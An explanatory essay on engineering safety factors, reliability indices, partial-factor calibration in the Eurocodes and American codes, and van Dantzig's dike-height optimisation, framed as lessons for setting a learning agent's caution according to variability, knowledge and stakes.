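# Safety factors and risk classes: what engineering and regulation teach about scaling an agent's caution to the stakes

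## What is a safety factor, and what is it meant to cover?

Engineers build bridges, cranes and aircraft to bear more than the loads they expect. They usually measure this reserve by the safety factor, the ratio of the load a structure can bear before it fails to the load its designers planned for. Similarly, regulators require more tests and supervision for products whose failure would be worse. Both practices are ways of deciding how much caution a case deserves, and both are old enough to have a record of successes and disasters. People who build AI systems that learn to act now have to make the same kind of decision.

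A safety factor is a structure's resistance, the force at which it breaks, divided by its load, the force it must bear. If a steel rod must hold up 10 kilonewtons (kN), about the weight of a small car, and breaks at 20 kN, its safety factor is 2. The units cancel, so the factor is the same in newtons or pounds. *Factors of safety* (Dr. Drang, 2025), a blog post by a pseudonymous engineer, gives an example from a manufacturer's table. A common one-inch wire rope breaks at 103,400 pounds, so with 20,000 pounds hanging from it, the factor is a little over 5.

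"Margin" is a broader term than "safety factor" and covers any reserve between expected demand and failure, whether expressed as a ratio or a difference. A rod that carries 10 kN and fails at 20 kN has a margin of 10 kN, or a factor of 2. *Safe Design* (Hansson 2006), an essay on the ethics of engineering, uses "safety margin" more narrowly, for reserves that are added rather than multiplied, such as the minimum distance between aircraft in flight. The choice between a ratio and a difference matters when the load changes. At a load of 100 kN, a factor of 2 gives a reserve of 100 kN, whereas a fixed reserve of 10 kN gives a factor of only 1.1.

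A hanging rod or rope has essentially one way to fail, but most structures have several, which engineers call failure modes. A horizontal beam can bend until it no longer springs back, it can buckle sideways and twist, a thin part of it can buckle while the rest holds, or the bolts and welds at its ends can give way. Each mode needs its own safety factor, because extra strength against bending doesn't make a weak bolt any stronger. Hansson notes that engineers may also measure the reserve in time instead of strength, by comparing the life they designed a part for with the years it actually serves.

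### From rule of thumb to statistics

Builders have added extra strength since antiquity, but explicit safety factors are recent. The earliest use of the term that Hansson found in the Oxford English Dictionary is from W. J. M. Rankine's 1858 manual of mechanics. In the 1860s, the German railway engineer A. Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for parts in tension. Values like these came from experience. Modlin and Zipay (2014), in *The 1.5 & 1.4 Ultimate Factors of Safety for Aircraft & Spacecraft*, a NASA briefing, trace the best-known safety factor in aviation to 1930, when the US Air Corps wrote a factor of 1.5 into its requirements, at first only for loads on the tail. Nobody could support the number statistically at the time, so engineers justified it by pointing out that aircraft with an implied factor of 1.5 were flying safely.

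The idea that design should rest on the averages and variances of loads and strengths dates to the 1920s, and the theory that made it workable to the 1960s, according to *Probabilistic Structural Integrity* (Zentuti, Booker and colleagues, 2018). With that theory, engineers could express the gap between expected performance and failure in standard deviations, a measure they call the reliability index. They could also replace the single overall factor with partial factors, each covering one sort of load or one material. For example, American building standards now typically multiply the weight of people and furniture on a floor by 1.6 but the weight of the building itself, which is easier to predict, by only 1.2.

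### What the factor covers

If engineers knew load and resistance exactly, a factor barely above 1 would do in every case, as Thoft-Christensen (2007), in *Papers*, points out. Everything beyond that is there because they don't. Standard accounts of structural mechanics, as Hansson reports them, give the factor five things to compensate for:

1. Loads higher than anyone foresaw. Somebody hangs 13 kN on the 10 kN rod.
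2. Material worse than foreseen, such as a weak batch of steel.
3. Imperfect theory of how the thing fails. The formula for the rod's strength leaves something out.
4. Failure mechanisms that nobody knows about yet.
5. Human error, for instance a slip in the design calculation.

A single reserve has to cover all five, and it is easily used up. Suppose the load on the rod reaches 13 kN, the steel is 20 per cent weaker than the table promised, and the formula overstates the strength by a quarter. The rod would easily survive any one of these errors alone. But when all three occur together, the weaker steel lowers its resistance from 20 kN to 16 kN, the error in the formula lowers it further to 12.8 kN, and the rod breaks under the 13 kN load.

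This may be why some engineers say the factor covers less. Modlin and Zipay say the aircraft factor of 1.5 covers loads in service above the design limit, deflections at those loads that could endanger the structure, and parts that are thinner than the calculation assumed but still within tolerance. They say it does not cover errors of analysis, poor design practice, variation in material properties or manufacturing mistakes. Other safeguards handle those. Material properties have their own statistical rules, quality inspectors are supposed to catch a wrongly drilled hole, and competent analysis is a precondition.

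The disagreement with Hansson's list is smaller than it looks. Extra metal makes up for a shortfall in strength whatever the cause, so the factor physically covers all five items. Modlin and Zipay reject planning on that coverage. An engineer who counts on the 1.5 factor to make up for careless modelling has already used some of the margin the aircraft will need in a thunderstorm. The purpose of a factor therefore depends on the other checks used with it, and the same number can be ample in one industry and thin in another.

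### Variability and lack of knowledge

Hansson's encyclopedia entry *Safety Factors* divides the five items into two kinds. It puts high loads and poor material under variability, and imperfect theory, unknown mechanisms and human error under genuine uncertainty, or lack of knowledge. Two rods from the same mill break at slightly different loads, and the crowd on a floor is larger on some days. With enough measurements, an engineer can describe such variability by a probability distribution. Lack of knowledge covers what the engineer has wrong or has never thought of, such as a mistake in the design calculation, which testing more rods will not reveal.

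Decision theorists make a similar distinction between choices with known probabilities and choices without them. Hansson's examples are a bet at roulette and a choice between two dinner parties. He adds that outside casinos and textbooks, almost no choice has fully known probabilities. An engineer who assigns a probability to a component's failure has usually chosen to simplify.

In practice the boundary between scatter and ignorance is blurred. Thoft-Christensen separates three kinds of uncertainty. Physical uncertainty is the actual scatter of loads, dimensions and strengths. Statistical uncertainty arises only from missing information, because engineers have measured too few samples to know that scatter well. Model uncertainty is the gap between what a formula predicts and what the structure does, and engineers can express it as the ratio of actual to predicted strength. If they test enough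 beams against the formula, they can estimate how that ratio is distributed and treat some of their ignorance about theory like the scatter in steel, but they can't do this for a mechanism nobody has imagined.

Failures happen at the extremes, when an unusually heavy load meets an unusually weak part, and measurements are scarcest there. Engineers often have too little data on a material to tell whether its strength follows, say, a gamma or a lognormal distribution. The two curves nearly agree in the middle but can differ enormously in the tails. So even when an engineer is dealing only with variability, the estimated chance of failure may depend on an arbitrary choice of curve. Hansson gives this as a major reason why designers often use safety factors instead of probabilities.

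Hansson also considers the possibility that the calculations themselves are wrong. Suppose a shipbuilder presents a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship, and analysts find the chance of sinking so low that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars for each life they could be expected to save. Hansson thinks a good engineer should include the lifeboats anyway, because the analysis may contain a mistake, and a calculation can't account for its own errors. This seems a good reason to keep some reserve against the unknown, but it supports a factor of 1.5 as well as it supports a factor of 5. Engineers choose the size based on what has worked. Galambos, a civil engineer writing about steel design, describes the values as the profession's judgement of what assures safety most of the time.

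That judgement can be expensive. *A history of the safety factors* (2011), an article in The Structural Engineer, remarks on how strange it is to compute stresses to a hundredth of a per cent and then add 50 to 100 per cent. Zentuti and colleagues, who would like to see probabilities in routine use, calculate that a forged steel foot pedal needs a section 33 mm deep with a conventional factor of 3, but only 22 mm with a probabilistic method. The thinner section may well be justified for a familiar part under 1,000 applications of a steady load, but it covers only the variation included in the model. In *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, Doorn and Hansson (2011) conclude that the two methods complement each other. In their view, probabilities help to set priorities and to judge what a safety measure achieves, but factors remain necessary for dangers to which nobody can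 attach a meaningful probability.

### Reasons for a larger margin

One reason to use a larger safety factor is that the load or the resistance varies more. Dr. Drang pictures the two as humps along a line, with failure possible where they overlap, so the designer has to set wider humps further apart. A water tank can hold only so much water, so its maximum load hardly varies and its factor could be modest. An office floor may carry a few desks or a packed crowd, so it would need a larger factor.

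Engineers also use a larger safety factor when they know less about a structure. NASA's usual factor against breakage for spacecraft structures is 1.4 when engineers have tested a dedicated prototype. They used 3.0 for the launch shroud of the Skylab space station, which they had not tested. Modlin and Zipay warn against making such figures a standing rule and say engineers should decide case by case whether analysis alone is good enough.

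The remaining reason, separate from the other two, is higher stakes. People accept that pencil leads snap, but they would not accept car tyres that burst as often, even if engineers understood both equally well. JCSS's *Requirements*, part of a model code from the Joint Committee on Structural Safety, tells designers to choose the level of reliability according to the possible harm to life, economic loss and social inconvenience of a failure, and the cost of reducing the risk.

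In toxicology, safety factors cover biological differences, gaps in the evidence and the severity of possible harm. In 1954, Arnold J. Lehman and O. Garth Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration proposed dividing the relevant harmless dose from animal experiments by 100 to get an acceptable daily intake for people. Toxicologists now usually explain the 100 as a factor of 10 for differences between animals and humans, multiplied by another 10 for differences among humans. Clausen and Cantwell's *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* lists further divisors, including one of up to 100 for an incomplete set of studies. The total can reach 1,000 or even 5,000 for substances that regulators believe have severe effects.

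Better knowledge does not always shrink the margin, because it can reduce uncertainty and still show that the danger is greater than assumed. Clausen and Cantwell point out that a toxicologist who learns more about how rats and humans differ may find that humans are far more sensitive to a substance than rats are, in which case the right divisor is larger than the default of 10.

Extra margin has drawbacks, so these reasons don't justify making it as large as possible. A tree with a thick trunk withstands storms but may lose the competition for light to a slender neighbour. Modlin and Zipay, who defend the factor of 1.5, estimate that cutting it to 1.25 would save about 10.5 per cent of an aircraft's structural weight but increase the number of situations the airframe could not survive.

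### Uniform and local margins

If variability, knowledge and stakes differ from case to case, the margin could differ too. A uniform margin is the same for every case, while a local margin is set case by case from the variability, knowledge or stakes found there. The aircraft factor is nearly uniform, since it is meant to be a single fixed requirement for each vehicle and each copy of it. A toxicologist who assembles a divisor for one substance is setting a local margin. Partial factors fall in between. They differ for furniture and concrete, but the code fixes them in advance and the engineer does not revise them for each building.

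A uniform margin is easy to use. Clausen and Cantwell give the example of the driver's rule of staying three seconds behind the car in front. The driver only has to count the seconds, which leaves attention free for the road. Because the margin is measured in seconds, the distance between the cars grows with speed, from 45 metres at 15 metres per second to 90 metres at 30 metres per second. But the rule does not adjust for ice, or for a tanker full of petrol ahead.

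The same difficulty comes up with learning agents, AI systems that choose actions using a policy or value estimates learned from data. Their designers often set how cautious they are with a single number, a conservatism parameter, which determines how much expected performance the agent gives up for caution. A warehouse robot with one such setting might spend most of its day moving empty boxes along an aisle it has driven thousands of times, and occasionally cross a corridor it has rarely seen, where a person might step out. The two places differ in their stakes and in how much relevant experience the robot's estimates are based on. A setting strict enough for the corridor can make the robot needlessly slow in the aisle, but loosening it to suit the aisle may make the robot dangerous in the corridor.

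## How does a margin follow from the variability of loads and materials?

A safety factor of 2 can be generous or barely adequate, depending on how much the load and the resistance vary. Suppose two steel rods each carry 10 kN on average and break at 20 kN on average. One holds up a water tank, so its load stays close to 10 kN. The other holds up a balcony that is nearly empty on most days and crowded on a few. The balcony rod is more likely to break, and engineers can calculate how much more likely if they make a few assumptions.

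### The reliability index

Call the resistance R and the load S. The reserve on any one occasion is M = R − S, and the rod breaks when M falls below zero. The mean of M is simply the mean of R minus the mean of S. To find its spread, engineers usually assume that R and S are independent, so that a heavy load is no more likely to meet weak steel than strong steel. The variances (the squares of the standard deviations) then add up, and the standard deviation of M is the square root of their sum. The reliability index is the mean of M divided by this standard deviation:

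β = (mean R − mean S) / √(var R + var S)

So β is the number of standard deviations between the average state of the rod and failure. If R and S follow normal distributions, M does too, and the failure probability is Φ(−β), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, Φ(−2), the chance that a normally distributed quantity falls more than two standard deviations below its mean, is about 2 per cent.

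Suppose the resistance of each rod has a standard deviation of 2 kN. Its coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, is then 10 per cent. If the tank's load also varies by 10 per cent, or 1 kN, the standard deviation of M is √(2² + 1²), about 2.24 kN. The average reserve is 10 kN, so β is about 4.5 and the failure probability is about 4 in a million. If the balcony's load varies by 30 per cent, or 3 kN, the standard deviation of M is √(2² + 3²), about 3.61 kN. This lowers β to about 2.8 and raises the failure probability to about 3 in a thousand. Both rods have a safety factor of 2, but the balcony rod is about 700 times more likely to break.

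As a rule of thumb, Vrouwenvelder (2014) writes in *Reliability based structural design*, the failure probability is roughly 10 to the power of −β for β between 1 and 4, so each extra unit cuts it about tenfold. Above 4 it falls faster. He also warns that such probabilities mean almost nothing unless the time period is stated, since a rod has many more chances to break in 50 years than in one. The Eurocodes, the common European standards for structural design, set a target β of 3.8 over 50 years for ordinary buildings, which corresponds to a failure probability of about 7 in 100,000. The target rises with the harm a failure would do.

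An engineer who starts from the target can run the calculation backwards. Let k be the safety factor on the means, and let r and s be the coefficients of variation of resistance and load. Dividing everything by the mean load gives

β = (k − 1) / √(k²r² + s²)

and squaring both sides leaves a quadratic equation for k. With β at 3.8, the tank rod needs a factor of about 1.77 and the balcony rod about 2.48. A uniform factor of 2 therefore makes the tank rod 13 per cent stronger than necessary and leaves the balcony rod 19 per cent too weak.

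Variation in resistance raises the required factor more than variation in load does. If the load varies by 20 per cent and the resistance by 10 per cent, the required factor is 2.10. Swapping the two percentages raises it to 4.26, because thickening a rod of variable material increases the scatter in its strength along with the average. Once the resistance varies by more than about 26 per cent, the formula has no solution, and no amount of extra material reaches the target.

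That result comes more from the assumed normal distribution than from the rod, because a normal curve gives some probability to absurdly low strengths, even negative ones. Engineers therefore often model strength with a lognormal distribution, which cannot go below zero. If both load and resistance are lognormal, the required factor falls from 4.26 to 2.36. For the original pair of rods, with a factor of 2, the failure probability becomes about 1 in 2 million for the tank rod and about 9 in 1,000 for the balcony rod. The means and standard deviations are unchanged, so the whole difference comes from the tails of the curves.

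### From one factor to several

Most engineers have neither the statistics nor the time to do this for every rod. Design codes give them a few fixed multipliers instead, which should lead to nearly the same result. Köhler (2021), in *Aspects of Structural Safety*, a university course text, explains how a target β splits into one requirement for the load and another for the resistance. Let u be the standard deviation of R divided by that of M, and w the standard deviation of S divided by that of M. These sensitivity factors measure how much of the total uncertainty comes from each side. With them, the formula for β can be rearranged into

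mean R − u × β × (standard deviation of R) = mean S + w × β × (standard deviation of S)

The left side is the design resistance, a pessimistic value for the rod's strength, and the right side is the design load, a pessimistic value for the load. The rod meets the target if its design resistance is at least as large as its design load.

For the balcony rod, the mean load multiplied by 1.88 and the mean resistance of 24.8 kN divided by 1.32 both equal 18.8 kN. For the tank rod, the factors are 1.19 on the load and 1.49 on the resistance, and both results are 11.9 kN. Multiplying each pair of factors gives the overall factors of 2.48 and 1.77. The partial factors thus divide the overall factor according to where the uncertainty lies, which is mostly in the crowd for the balcony and mostly in the steel for the tank.

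Because u and w each depend on both standard deviations, an engineer would have to solve the whole problem before splitting it into load and strength. The Eurocodes avoid this by fixing u at 0.8 and w at 0.7. The squares of the true values always add up to 1, whereas the squares of the fixed values add up to 1.13, so the fixed values usually give a larger margin than needed. They require a mean strength of 18.2 kN instead of 17.7 kN for the tank rod, and 25.8 kN instead of 24.8 kN for the balcony rod. They give too small a margin only when nearly all the uncertainty is in the load or nearly all of it is in the strength. Fixing the values usually takes a little more steel, but it lets a committee set the factor for steel without knowing what will hang from it.

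Codes apply partial factors to characteristic values, which are usually more cautious than averages. For a material, the characteristic value is typically the strength that only 5 per cent of samples fall below. For wind or snow, it is the load that has a 2 per cent chance of occurring in any given year, or about once in 50 years. For permanent loads, such as the building's weight, it is usually just the mean. The partial factor covers the remaining distance from the characteristic value to the design value. In the rods, the 5 per cent strength is 84 per cent of the mean and the design strength is about 70 per cent, so the partial factor for the steel is 1.2.

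Judging a partial factor requires knowing which value it multiplies or divides. The Eurocode factor for the yield strength of steel is 1.00, so the margin comes from the low characteristic strength it divides. According to *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes* (Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen, 2023), only about 1 steel sample in 10,000 falls below that strength. Masonry has a factor of 1.5, but it divides a strength that 1 sample in 20 falls below.

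Engineers using the Eurocodes commonly multiply permanent loads by 1.35 and the less predictable variable loads by 1.5. Köhler and colleagues put the coefficient of variation of a structure's own weight at 2.5 per cent for steel, 5 per cent for concrete and 10 per cent for timber. For extreme snow it is 20 per cent, and the models that convert snow on the ground into load on a roof have an uncertainty of 26 per cent. Combined, the two give a variation of about 33 per cent.

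A single overall factor can't reflect this difference. In a 1980 report for the US National Bureau of Standards, Bruce Ellingwood and three other engineers compare two concrete roofs under the same snow, one a heavy slab and the other a thin folded plate. If both are designed with the same allowable stress, the heavy roof is safer because most of its load is its own weight, which is predictable. Suppose the weight varies by 5 per cent, the snow by 30 per cent and the resistance by 10 per cent, and both roofs have an overall factor of 2. If weight makes up four-fifths of the load, β is about 4.7. If it makes up one-fifth, β is about 3.2, and failure is roughly 500 times more likely.

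The problem gets worse when one load counteracts another. The report describes a wall whose own weight compresses it by 400 pounds per square inch (psi) while the wind pulls on one edge with 500 psi. The net pull is 100 psi and the material can bear 200 psi, so the wall appears to have a safety factor of 2. But if the wind pulls 20 per cent harder than planned, with 600 psi, the net pull doubles to 200 psi and no margin is left. Engineers have blamed this effect for the collapse of the Ferrybridge cooling towers in England. With partial factors, the designer multiplies the wind load by 1.3 and the helpful weight by 0.9. The net pull is then 290 psi, more than the material can bear, so the wall fails the check at the design stage.

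### How a committee calibrates the factors

Until the 1960s, code writers chose safety factors by judgement. *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design*, a NIST retrospective by Ellingwood, gives 5/3 as an example.

The team at the National Bureau of Standards wanted to replace these judgements with factors derived from statistics. They first calculated β for typical members designed under the codes of 1979. Steel and concrete beams carrying ordinary floor loads had a β of about 2.5 to 2.8. Concrete beams with minimal reinforcement against shear, a sliding failure across the beam, had a β of only 2.0. A typical brick wall in compression had a β of 7.4 if an inspector had checked the workmanship, and 4.7 if not. Beams under earthquake loads had a β of about 2 in Boston and 1.5 in Los Angeles. Engineers had regarded all of these designs as acceptable, and few could have known how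 much β varied among them.

The team then took rough averages as targets: 3.0 for weight combined with floor loads or snow, 2.5 where wind was involved and 1.75 for earthquakes. Next they looked for load factors that would bring designs close to those targets. For ordinary floors, this gave the current American factors of 1.2 for permanent loads and 1.6 for variable loads. The team proposed the same load factors for steel, concrete and masonry, and left each material's own committee to choose a resistance factor. Separate load factors for each material could have brought designs nearer to the targets, but many buildings combine these materials, and an engineer would have had to calculate the same load several times. The American load standard adopted the scheme in 1982, and code writers in Canada, Australia, Japan and Europe later took up similar ones.

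Modern committees can automate the search. They choose a set of representative structures, calculate β for each with a trial set of factors, and square the difference between β and the target. They then adjust the factors to minimize the sum of these squares, usually giving common structures more weight than rare ones.

Köhler's course text compares one overall factor with separate partial factors for a beam of varying length that carries its own weight plus a load at its middle. The central load dominates in short beams, and the beam's own weight dominates in long ones. The squared deviations add up to 1.88 with the best overall factor and 0.026 with the best partial factors. Changing the overall factor makes every length safer or every length less safe, while separate factors allow different corrections for short and long beams.

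The gain is smaller in a real code, but still large. Köhler and colleagues examined 810 design cases covering nine combinations of material and failure mode. With the existing Eurocode load factors and the simplest rule for combining loads, the average β was 3.74, just below the target of 3.8. But individual cases ranged from 2.4 (about 8 failures in a thousand) to 4.5 (about 3 in a million), with a standard deviation of 0.46. They then gave wind, snow and imposed loads (people, furniture and stored goods) their own factors and recalibrated.

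| Load | Existing factor | Calibrated factor |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 1.35 | 1.19 |
| Imposed | 1.5 | 1.60 |
| Wind | 1.5 | 1.94 |
| Snow | 1.5 | 2.35 |

The standard deviation of β fell from 0.46 to 0.24. Most of the remaining spread was between materials, whose factors Köhler and colleagues had not changed. They stress the savings in material, since a structure with a β of 4.5 contains more concrete or steel than its target requires.

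An uneven β also reduces safety, even when the average β is right. If half of all structures have a β of 3.3 and the other half 4.3, the average is 3.8. But the average failure probability is more than three times what it would be if every structure were at 3.8, because the weaker half fails so much more often. The sum of squares doesn't reflect this, because a β half a unit too high adds as much to it as a β half a unit too low. Vrouwenvelder mentions the alternative of requiring the average failure probability to stay below the target. Weak structures dominate that average, so a committee using this requirement would be more reluctant to leave any structure with a low β.

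Every calibration also depends on the statistics that go into it. Formichi, Landi and Croce (2025), in *A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors*, studied the maps of wind and snow loads that European engineers design for, and found that several countries had deliberately set the values high. Designs met the Eurocode targets once this reserve was included. Without it, the partial factors seemed to need an increase that the researchers consider unjustified. Köhler and colleagues assume characteristic snow loads with no such reserve, so a factor of 2.35 might count the same caution twice in a country whose map already overstates snow loads. Köhler and colleagues call their factors preliminary, and they note that nobody has reported more failures in the countries whose combination rules give a lower average β.

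Old data cause a similar problem. The American bridge code's target β is 3.5 for a single girder, or about 2 failures in 10,000, according to a report for the Missouri Department of Transportation. *Revised load and resistance factors for the AASHTO LRFD Bridge Design Specifications* (Nowak and Iatsko, 2017) recalculates the code's factors, which were based on statistics from the 1970s and early 1980s.

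### Should probabilities replace factors?

If committees derive safety factors from failure probabilities, engineers might do better to use the probabilities directly, as Alfred Freudenthal, a pioneer of the probabilistic theory, argued. In *Safety and the Probability of Structural Failure* (1956), he set out ways to calculate factors from the expected variation of loads and strengths. In *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* (1962), he called the probability of failure the "only rational quantitative measure" of safety.

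Freudenthal's argument starts from the fact that load and resistance both vary, so their ratio varies too. The balcony rod has a factor of 2 on an average day, but it might have 1.3 on the day of a party. The factor of 2 is therefore only the middle of a distribution. The failure probability is the share of that distribution below 1, where the load exceeds the resistance, and this is what matters to people standing on the balcony. He added that the probability has to refer to a length of service, because designing for an infinite life is as unrealistic as designing for no chance of failure. *Reliability Bases of Structural Safety and Design* (1974) likewise holds that under uncertainty engineers can assure safety only in terms of the probability of survival.

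Doorn and Hansson object that most applications involve too much uncertainty for anyone to obtain an objective probability of failure or an objective value for the damage. The formula for β requires a distribution for everything it covers, and engineers have none for drawing errors or unknown kinds of corrosion. Leaving such dangers out makes the calculated probability of failure too low, and inventing a distribution for them makes the result look more certain than it is. Engineers can still add a safety margin, such as extra steel, without knowing the probability of failure or the value of the damage.

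Supporters of the probabilistic method concede much of this. Vrouwenvelder writes that data are usually too scarce to read the calculated probabilities as frequencies. Engineers treat them as degrees of belief, which they can revise when they learn more. Under this interpretation, a β of 3.8 is not a forecast that 7 in 100,000 buildings will collapse within 50 years. Read as a frequency, the brick wall's β of 7.4 would mean a failure rate of about 1 in 15 trillion, which is far below any plausible chance that the builder made a serious mistake.

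A probability can be wrong in absolute terms and still be useful for comparing designs. The team at the National Bureau of Standards calculated β for existing and new designs with the same assumptions, so errors common to both largely cancel out. *Reliability requirements for structural engineering decision making* (Köhler, 2020), a discussion draft, makes a related argument about gross human error. The most economical thickness for a beam depends on how much each extra millimetre reduces the failure probability, not on the probability itself. Engineers can therefore find the best thickness without counting gross errors that would bring the beam down at any thickness.

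This works for blunders such as forgetting the bolts, but not for a slip that overstates the beam's strength by 20 per cent, because a thicker beam may still hold. Doorn and Hansson's objection is strongest for moderate errors like this.

*Safety Factors and Probability in Structural Design* (1969) proposed a compromise in which engineers set an allowable risk but combine it with an "uncertainty factor" for incomplete information and imperfect knowledge. Clausen and Cantwell reconcile the two sides differently, by treating safety factor rules as methods for reaching a decision rather than criteria for what makes it right. An engineer could then agree with Freudenthal that a design is safe enough when its failure probability is low enough, and still use factors to reach such a design. Design codes already divide the work roughly this way. Committees calculate with probabilities, and design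 engineers apply the factors the committees publish.

Calibrated factors probably still contain some reserve against dangers for which nobody has a probability distribution. Committees based their targets on buildings that had stood up well, and the large older factors in those buildings had covered mistakes as well as heavy loads. Nobody knows how large this reserve is.

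## How much more margin do higher stakes call for?

A code committee that takes its target reliability from older buildings still has to decide how much higher the target should be for a hospital than for a barn. The Dutch mathematician David van Dantzig worked on a similar problem in the 1950s, when he used the damage a flood would do to calculate how high a dike should be.

### The optimal height of a dike

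On 1 February 1953, a storm flooded the southwestern Netherlands and killed more than 1,800 people. Van Dantzig (1956), in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*, recalls that engineers used to build dikes just high enough for the highest flood on record. The 1953 flood was far higher than any before it. Tide records showed no sign of an upper limit, so water could overtop a dike of any practical height. The government therefore had to decide how low a chance of flooding was worth paying for.

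TU Delft's *Optimization Example*, a page of an online engineering textbook, sets out a simplified version of his calculation. Let h be the height of the dike in metres and P the probability that the water rises above it in a given year. Along the Dutch coast, this probability falls roughly exponentially with height:

P = e^(−(h − A)/B)

A and B are constants estimated from tide records. Raising the dike by B metres divides the flood probability by e, or about 2.7.

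Van Dantzig assumed that water coming over the dike would destroy everything behind it. If the damage is D, the expected damage is P × D per year. The government could cover this forever with a fund of P × D / r, where r is the interest rate minus the growth rate of the wealth behind the dike. If each extra metre of dike costs I, the present height is h₀ and the fixed cost of starting work is I₀, then

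total cost = I₀ + I × (h − h₀) + P × D / r

Raising the dike increases the building cost at a rate of I per metre, and reduces the fund at a rate of P × D / (B × r) per metre. The total is lowest where these two rates are equal, which gives

P = I × B × r / D

For South Holland, the figures were D = 24.2 billion guilders, I = 40.1 million guilders per metre, B = 0.33 m and r = 0.015. These give an optimal flood probability of about 8 in a million per year and, with A = 1.96 m, an optimal dike height of about 5.83 m. The calculation starts from dikes of 3.25 m, which the water would overtop about once in 50 years. Raising them to the optimal height would cost a little over 200 million guilders and shrink the fund needed for flood damage from 32 billion guilders to 13 million.

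Politicians settled on a design water level of 5.00 m, which had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being exceeded each year. By the formula, this saved 33 million guilders in building costs but added nearly 150 million in expected damage. *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas* (Eijgenraam, 2006) attributes the lower standard partly to a guess by the government's advisers that floods would be 12.5 times rarer than water above the design level. That would have brought the flood probability back to 8 in a million per year, but dikes can also fail without water coming over the top. Van Dantzig thought the standard was far too low.

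### Ten times the damage

If a flood would do ten times as much damage, the optimal flood probability is ten times lower, but the dike has to be only 0.33 × ln 10 = 0.76 m higher. The extra height costs about 30 million guilders. Another tenfold increase in damage adds another 0.76 m, because the probability of a flood falls exponentially as the dike gets higher.

The formula also implies that the expected damage at the optimum, P × D, equals I × B × r. For South Holland this is about 200,000 guilders per year, regardless of how much a flood would destroy.

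Because the optimal height depends so weakly on the damage D, a rough estimate of the stakes can be good enough. Van Dantzig did not know how to put a price on human lives, so he considered doubling the material damage to account for them. With the 1953 figures, this amounts to about a million guilders for each life lost. He thought this was far more than anyone would accept as a general norm, yet doubling D raises the optimal dike by only 23 cm. He also thought people would willingly spend more than a million guilders on dikes to avoid a million in flood damage, because floods also cause disease, shock and disorganisation. He proposed multiplying the material damage by a factor that covers both the deaths and these other harms, and left the choice of factor to the responsible authorities.

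Errors in B matter much more. When van Dantzig's colleagues analysed a group of storms that had followed similar paths, their estimate of the extra height needed to halve the flood probability rose from 21 cm to 25 cm. With the other South Holland figures unchanged, this 4 cm increase adds about 0.6 m to the optimal dike height, nearly as much as a tenfold increase in damage would. Better knowledge of rare storms could therefore be more useful for designing dikes than a precise value for the property they protect.

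### Heavier tails

All this depends on the exponential tail. Suppose instead that the flood probability follows a power law, P = (c/h)^a, where c is a constant and a determines how quickly the probability falls. Doubling the height then divides the probability by 2^a, whatever the height was before. Minimising the same total cost gives

h^(a+1) = a × c^a × D / (I × r)

so the optimal height grows as D^(1/(a+1)). For a = 2, ten times the damage multiplies the height by the cube root of 10, about 2.15. A dike with an optimal height of 5.83 m would have to be 12.6 m high, an increase of 6.7 m instead of 0.76 m.

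Even with this much higher dike, the expected yearly damage more than doubles when a = 2, because the optimal flood probability falls to about a fifth of its old value instead of a tenth. At the other extreme, some loads have a hard limit. Once a support can safely bear a full water tank, higher stakes give no reason to strengthen it against a heavier load, though they may still justify extra margin in case the steel is weak.

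As with the strength of materials, the data are too scarce to show which tail is right. The exponential curve fitted the high tides at Hook of Holland from 1888 to 1937 very closely, but van Dantzig was using it to estimate floods expected once in 100,000 years or less often. He noted that the highest floods tended to be above the curve, perhaps because a different kind of storm caused them. Friction, however, might make extreme levels rarer than the curve predicts. He kept the exponential because it was the only result the data supported, but admitted that nobody had grounds to assume it would hold in the long run.

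Earthquakes seem to have a heavier tail. JRC's *The second generation Eurocodes* (2025) presents new European rules under which a building of normal importance must avoid collapse in an earthquake expected once in 1,600 years, and the most critical buildings in one expected once in 5,000 years. The corresponding multipliers on a reference earthquake are 1.5 and 2.2, so an event about three times rarer requires designing for forces nearly 50 per cent larger. These numbers are close to a power law with a = 3. If that law continued to hold, designing for an earthquake ten times rarer would require about 2.15 times the strength.

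### Growth and timing

The optimal dike height changes over time because the land sinks, the sea rises and the wealth behind the dike grows. In his fuller model, Van Dantzig dealt with the first two by having the dikes raised periodically, by about 75 cm every 75 years in his most pessimistic case. Each raise would restore the original flood probability.

Eijgenraam, an economist at the Dutch government's economic policy bureau, showed that keeping the flood probability constant can't be optimal when wealth grows. If a region becomes four times as wealthy, the same flood probability means four times the expected damage, so a higher dike is worth its cost. Van Dantzig sized the first heightening for all future growth but ignored that growth in the later ones. Eijgenraam's solution instead keeps the expected yearly damage within a fixed band, so the flood probability must fall as wealth grows.

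Van Dantzig had also left out the question of when to build, since the need was clearly immediate after the 1953 flood. Eijgenraam treats safety like warehouse stock, which runs down gradually until it is worth reordering. It is time to raise the dike when the work would reduce expected yearly damage by as much as the yearly interest on its cost. Checking only that total benefits exceed the cost can lead to building far too early when wealth is growing, because most of the benefits lie far in the future.

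With van Dantzig's pessimistic figures for Central Holland, the correction lowers the first heightening only slightly, from 248 cm to 236 cm. Later heightenings increase from 75 cm every 75 years to 129 cm every 73 years. About 73 cm of each later heightening offsets the rising water, and the other 56 cm offsets the growth in wealth, which would slightly more than quadruple in that time. The Dutch economy actually grew by about 3.8 per cent a year after 1953. At that rate, with interest at 4 per cent, van Dantzig's r would be only 0.002, and his formula would give an absurdly high first dike, while Eijgenraam's gives 233 cm.

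The corrected model in *Optimal Strategies for Flood Prevention* became the basis for new Dutch standards, which followed a dispute over a state committee's proposal to make every existing standard ten times stricter.

### From stakes to consequence classes

Engineers can't do such a calculation for every building, so design codes sort structures into consequence classes, each with its own target reliability. CEN's *Eurocode* (2020), a draft of the second-generation European code, gives three classes for ordinary use. Engineers judge the possible loss of life separately from the economic, social and environmental harm, and the worse of the two determines the class.

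| Consequence class | Target β over 50 years | Failure probability over 50 years | Load multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| CC1, lower | 3.3 | about 5 in 10,000 | 0.9 |
| CC2, normal | 3.8 | about 7 in 100,000 | 1.0 |
| CC3, higher | 4.3 | about 9 in a million | 1.1 |

The multiplier applies to the partial factors for harmful loads. An engineer designing a CC3 building therefore multiplies permanent loads by about 1.49 instead of 1.35, and variable loads by 1.65 instead of 1.5. This 10 per cent increase in load is supposed to reduce the failure probability by a factor of about eight.

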